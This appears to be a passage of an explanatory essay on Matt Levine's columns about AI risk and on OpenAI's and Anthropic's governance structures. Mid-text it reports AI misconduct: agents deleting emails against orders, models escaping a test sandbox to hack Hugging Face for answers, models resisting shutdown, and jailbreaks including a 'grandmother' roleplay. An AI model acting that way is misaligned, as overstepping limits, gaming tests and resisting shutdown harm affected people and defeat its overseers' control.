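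A former Google employee alleged that the company had helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage in 2024, when Google's published principles ruled out using its AI for weapons. Because those principles had also appeared in Google's federal filings, the employee complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had misled its investors. Levine wrote that if this sort of complaint saves humanity from evil war robots, he will expect at least a share of the Nobel Peace Prize.

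The legal theory only works against a company that tells investors one thing and does another. If Google had never told them that it would stay out of weapons, it would not have misled them by helping with drones. A company that openly announces a dangerous project has much less to fear from securities law.

Ten days later, in *Insider Trading on War* (2026), Levine wrote about AI agents as victims of fraud. Hackers often get into a company by calling an employee, pretending to be the boss and demanding a new password immediately. Levine predicted that they would soon do the same to AI agents, using flattery, fear or a false sense of urgency. He recalled an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run its office vending machine, and people tried to talk the agent into giving away snacks and tungsten cubes. An ordinary vending machine would never give away a tungsten cube, he wrote, but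 some humans would if you asked nicely. A computer that handles situations as an intelligent human would may therefore fall for the same tricks. He added that he could probably get a trillion-dollar valuation for an AI that just does financial crimes.

In *Kalshi Found Some Insider Traders* (February 25, 2026), Levine discussed a real case in which a hacker persuaded Claude to help attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. He paired this with a story about a philosopher who got the Chinese model DeepSeek to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play his late grandmother. He found DeepSeek's answer "embarrassing at the level of AI alignment and also of prose style". In both cases the bad intention came from a person, and the model failed to detect it or to refuse. An AI that is easily persuaded can be dangerous without any plan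 of its own, a risk that Levine's example of the insider trading robot leaves out.

### Levine on the danger of extinction

These jokes make the risk from AI look like ordinary misconduct. In them, a model cheats under pressure, or does something terrible because its owners asked only for money. Levine has not claimed that this is the only risk. Just before the yacht joke he wrote, "Possibly future rogue AIs will do evil things we can't even comprehend".

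He was just as uncertain later in that column, when he discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Levine told what he called a somewhat exaggerated story about how its followers had moved from saving lives in poor countries to preventing human extinction by AI, but he also wrote that "for all I know they're right about AI extinction too".

It bothered Levine that the reasoning has no obvious place to stop. He saw no obvious reason to prefer a 90 percent chance of doing 100 points' worth of good to a 30 percent chance of 500 points, or a 5 percent chance of 5,000. These are worth 90, 150 and 250 points on average, so a person who follows the averages will choose the least likely success and then look for something even less likely and even larger. He compared this to carbon credits. Planting trees is a straightforward way to earn them,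 but he had read about a scheme that earned them by keeping kangaroos from eating trees on dry land, and about researchers who thought it did not work. Longer chains of causes are harder to check, which is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the danger but does not show that the danger is small.

Since then, AI agents have misbehaved outside simulations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) listed three cases from three weeks in early 2026. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop. The third, a Chinese agent, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which resembles the scenarios in Levine's jokes.

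A much more serious case followed in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment during a security test, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. They used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for the test's answers. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and counted about 700 agents that took part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organizations.

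Levine's account of misconduct fits the agents' motive fairly well. They had a test to pass and sought information about the scoring, as a student might break into a teacher's office. But they were not after money, and a stressed trader does not have hundreds of colleagues who can find unknown software flaws and join in. Even when the motive is familiar, the damage depends on what the cheat is able to do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argued that every company should rethink how it secures its agents.

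It is also unclear who, if anyone, committed a crime. Prosecutors can charge a human trader who uses an inside tip, but no person told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treated it as an open question whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

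## OpenAI's move towards an ordinary company structure, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, seven months after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, Levine made a joke about the company that Willison saved on his blog. OpenAI's founders had wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, away from commercial pressure. Levine wrote that now "every once in a while" OpenAI "shoots out a new AI firm" that wants to build AGI safely, away from the commercial pressure at OpenAI. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is the most successful of these firms.

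The new firms also need computers and researchers, so they have to raise money from people who expect a return. OpenAI had tried to deal with this problem by capping what its investors could earn, but by the autumn of 2024 it was negotiating to remove the caps.

### Who owned the profits

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and in return it had a claim on a share of the profits that changed as the profits grew. Levine set out the tiers, which The Wall Street Journal had reported, on October 21, 2024, in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024):

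- The first $194 million would go to earlier investors, and Microsoft would get nothing.
- Microsoft would get 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, and the early investors and employees would share the rest.
- In the next tier Microsoft would get 49 percent, employees 41 percent, other investors 8 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent.
- Above the caps, all the profit would go to the nonprofit.

Levine did not know where the 49 percent tier ended, so he left that number blank. If OpenAI made $30 billion in profit over its lifetime and that total still fell within the 49 percent tier, Microsoft would get $12.975 billion of the $17.3 billion tier and 49 percent of the last $12.506 billion, for a total of about $19.1 billion. The nonprofit, which controlled the company, would get 2 percent of that last $12.506 billion, or about $0.25 billion, which is less than 1 percent of the total profit.

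Levine assumed that Microsoft could earn up to ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion. It would reach that cap once OpenAI had made about $272 billion in profit, and by then the nonprofit would have collected only about $5 billion. If the other investors had also reached their caps, all further profit would go to the nonprofit, which would have about $733 billion once OpenAI's lifetime profit reached $1 trillion. The nonprofit would therefore get a large share of the profit only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

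The caps also did little to restrain OpenAI before that point. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their money, which the economist Luigi Zingales called "almost infinite return" in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. Until OpenAI had made an enormous amount of money, its investors and employees had the same reasons to want more profit as those at any other company.

OpenAI now wanted to replace these claims with ordinary stock. To work out how much Microsoft should get, Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley and OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs. Levine pointed out that Morgan Stanley would have to argue that OpenAI's profits would be fairly modest, since Microsoft would then be due about 75 percent of them. Goldman would argue that the profits would be so enormous that Microsoft would hit its cap and should be happy with 10 percent. OpenAI had once warned investors that it was hard to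 know what role money would play after AGI, and Levine assumed that this warning would be on the first page of Goldman's presentation. He said it gave him "physical pain" that he had never told a client anything like it when he worked at Goldman.

He also argued that OpenAI could have become a for-profit company and kept the tiers and caps, because the conversion did not require it to give Microsoft ordinary stock. But new investors would then have had to value Microsoft's strange claim before they could tell what their own shares were worth, which would have made the shares harder to sell. On this account, the caps were inconvenient for a company that needed to keep raising money, and they could be dropped without anyone deciding that the mission no longer mattered.

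### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but much less power. On May 5, 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control while the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that this type of company doesn't limit how much an investor can make.

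The next day, in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) described his "dumb simple model" of OpenAI, in which a nonprofit controls a business whose investors have complicated claims on its profits. The May plan kept the nonprofit in control and replaced those claims with stock.

Altman told employees that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* that profits would be low in a truly competitive market, so the caps would do no harm. Investors' behaviour supports his argument. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, reportedly made removing the caps a condition of its funding, which would have been pointless if it expected never to reach them.

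OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes 18 months of negotiations involving "an army of lawyers, investment bankers, and two state attorneys general." The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, much closer to Goldman's position in Levine's imaginary argument, and employees and other investors held the other 47 percent. The foundation will also get more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, though OpenAI did not say how much.

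The table compares the nonprofit's old claim with its new one. It uses Levine's assumed cap, applies it to every investor at once, and treats 26 percent of the stock as 26 percent of lifetime profits. It leaves out the extra stock and any shares OpenAI sells later.

| OpenAI's lifetime profit | Microsoft, old tiers | Nonprofit, old tiers | Nonprofit, 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | nothing | $0.26 billion |
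| $30 billion | $19.1 billion | $0.25 billion | $7.8 billion |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $40.8 billion |
| $360 billion | $137.5 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | $733 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with the stock if OpenAI makes less than about $360 billion and worse if it makes more. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. He argued that most of the money OpenAI might make comes from scenarios where it makes more than $1 trillion, in which the old claim was far better. He cited $272 billion as Levine's estimate of the old cap, but Levine had made up the ten-times multiple as an illustration and said he had no idea what the real one was. Mowshowitz thought $272 billion was too low. A higher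 cap would have left more money to investors and so made the nonprofit's loss smaller.

The exchange also changed the nonprofit's financial incentives. Under the old tiers, it had almost no financial interest in whether OpenAI made $10 billion or $100 billion. It now benefits from every extra dollar, as the other shareholders do, although its directors are supposed to stop the company from making money unsafely.

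### What control the nonprofit kept

Critics of the May plan had worried more about control than about money. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued to the two attorneys general that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* argued that the old nonprofit ran the business directly and could stop the release of a dangerous model, but a nonprofit that only chose the company's directors would have to rely on them to stop it.

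The final terms partly addressed both complaints. According to Mowshowitz, the foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release without formal justification, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee may not consider competition or market timing, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board.

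The attorneys general also kept a role for themselves. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

Mowshowitz was furious about the money but thought these terms had "real teeth". He regretted that the foundation could not fire the chief executive directly, as the nonprofit's directors had done in one video call in 2023. The foundation would now have to persuade the company's board to do it or replace that board first. At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had almost the same members. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values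 on the business.

Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a rival AI company, brought the most prominent legal challenge to OpenAI's change of direction. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money. Musk lost in 2026, as StationLM's *Elon's Big Loss, Trump's Stock Trades, and OpenAI vs. Apple* recorded in its summary of a podcast. A defendant can win such a case without showing that it kept its promises, so the result does not settle whether OpenAI stayed faithful to its mission. After the ruling, holding OpenAI to that mission was mainly up to the foundation's directors and the attorneys general.

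### Founders who cannot be fired

OpenAI's original structure was meant to let a board overrule the founders, but by 2026 several AI companies were trying the opposite safeguard of making sure nobody could. Levine (2026), in *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, wrote that they were doing this because all technology founders love control, and AI founders also think they are making something uniquely dangerous that must not fall into "the wrong (BlackRock's) hands". BlackRock is a giant asset manager that votes the shares of millions of savers. Levine quoted Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how to vote.

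This is Levine's 2023 joke about Altman from the chief executive's point of view, since Musk fears the people who can remove him. Musk's argument works only if the founder is the most trustworthy person involved, and OpenAI's old directors had decided that Altman was not.

Control also does not remove the wish to make money. Levine explained why in his April 1, 2026 Bloomberg column, *OpenAI Is Almost Public*. Directors may listen to shareholders because shareholders can vote them out, but also because the directors own stock themselves and want the respect of other executives at the golf club. Public shareholders of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, have no votes, so an investor who wanted layoffs there could only publish a letter. The stock rose 13 percent on the news. Levine took the rise as a sign that shareholders without votes might have some influence, though he thought Snap's terrible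 performance since it went public suggested they might not.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic combined founders' control with an outside check when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced the shares at $83 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, used the company's securities filing to describe its five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

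Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds the one Class F share. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profit. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

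The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the one Class T share, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and never expires. The share gives the trustees no financial stake. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders' share elects the remaining directors. Amazon and Google, which are also business partners, hold stock that normally has no votes.

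*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that Anthropic's trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board by 2025 at the latest, but its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. In October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

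The founders may also be able to get around the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that they and the employees together can overrule it. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman and the staff had to threaten to leave to beat the board. A similar alliance at Anthropic could act through the company's own rules without such a threat.

Another weakness is who can sue the trustees. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift* says these stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be unlikely to sue those who allowed something profitable and unsafe.

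Anthropic warned its new shareholders about misaligned AI, disclosing in its prospectus that models, including its own, have tried to resist shutdown and have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Byrne Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, remarked that such a risk factor would have belonged in science fiction a few years earlier. Levine had predicted in May 2023 that companies would have to warn shareholders how AI could hurt their business or face lawsuits, though he was thinking of businesses that might lose customers to ChatGPT.

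### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a founder runs a clean company and sells it to the public. A bidder then offers a higher price for the shares, which it can afford because it will make the company dirty and more profitable. Most shareholders might prefer a clean company, but each owns too few shares to change the outcome, so they do not feel responsible for it and they sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and make the company dirty first.

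Anthropic's structure is well designed to stop this, because no bidder can win control by buying shares from the public while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. However, *Amoral Drift* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, and that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a large share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can only sell, but these groups can stop the company from operating.

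The public offering gave Anthropic more shareholders of this kind, who have leverage even without votes. Zinner reported that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google bought about $10 billion.

Levine and the Harvard chapter give compatible explanations of OpenAI's changes. Levine wrote that investors had a practical veto after 2023, and a year later he showed how the caps got in the way of selling stock. The chapter explains why the pressure continues even when nobody is threatening the board. Neither explanation assumes that anyone was unusually greedy. Mowshowitz compared the problem to AI alignment, because in both cases an "unnatural" form of control has to survive constant pressure to remove it.

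The chapter considers ways of paying superstakeholders differently. A company could give its staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could choose easy measures. Staff usually receive such shares after about three years, while the harm from their research might take decades to appear. The company could also borrow at low interest, using debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone who benefited from abandoning it. This works only if enough lenders accept a low return because they care about the mission, and AI companies need enormous sums.

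### Can a company be held to a purpose?

Some companies have kept such arrangements for a long time. The Elysian, an online magazine, gave Novo Nordisk, Bosch and the Guardian as examples of businesses with nonprofit-controlled boards. *Amoral Drift* reviews research which finds that foundation-owned companies tend to be reasonably profitable, and that they keep to their purpose better when the foundation's directors are separate from the managers and when those directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little separation, and Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, may find it hard to feel like owners. Few of the older companies faced competition as expensive as the AI race.

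Anthropic offers some newer evidence. On November 30, 2026, ten days after Broadcom bought its shares, Fortune reported that the company had paused work on its next model to improve safety and security. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks. A company that cared only about its share price would have had little reason to pause, so this counts against the simplest version of amoral drift. But the pause was a small sacrifice for a company that had just raised so much money, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The founders also chose to pause, and nobody has yet seen the trust force them to act against their wishes.

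The clearest success for the nonprofit's side came from two attorneys general. After they became involved, OpenAI dropped its plan to sideline the nonprofit, and they obtained written powers over safety that the directors of 2023 never had. They could do this because OpenAI began as a charity, and state officials supervise what happens to a charity's assets. Anthropic has never been a charity, so if its founders and its trust both gave up on its stated purpose, the law would leave the matter largely to its stockholders. For this reason, *Amoral Drift* concludes that people who think AI is dangerous should not rely on companies to govern themselves.
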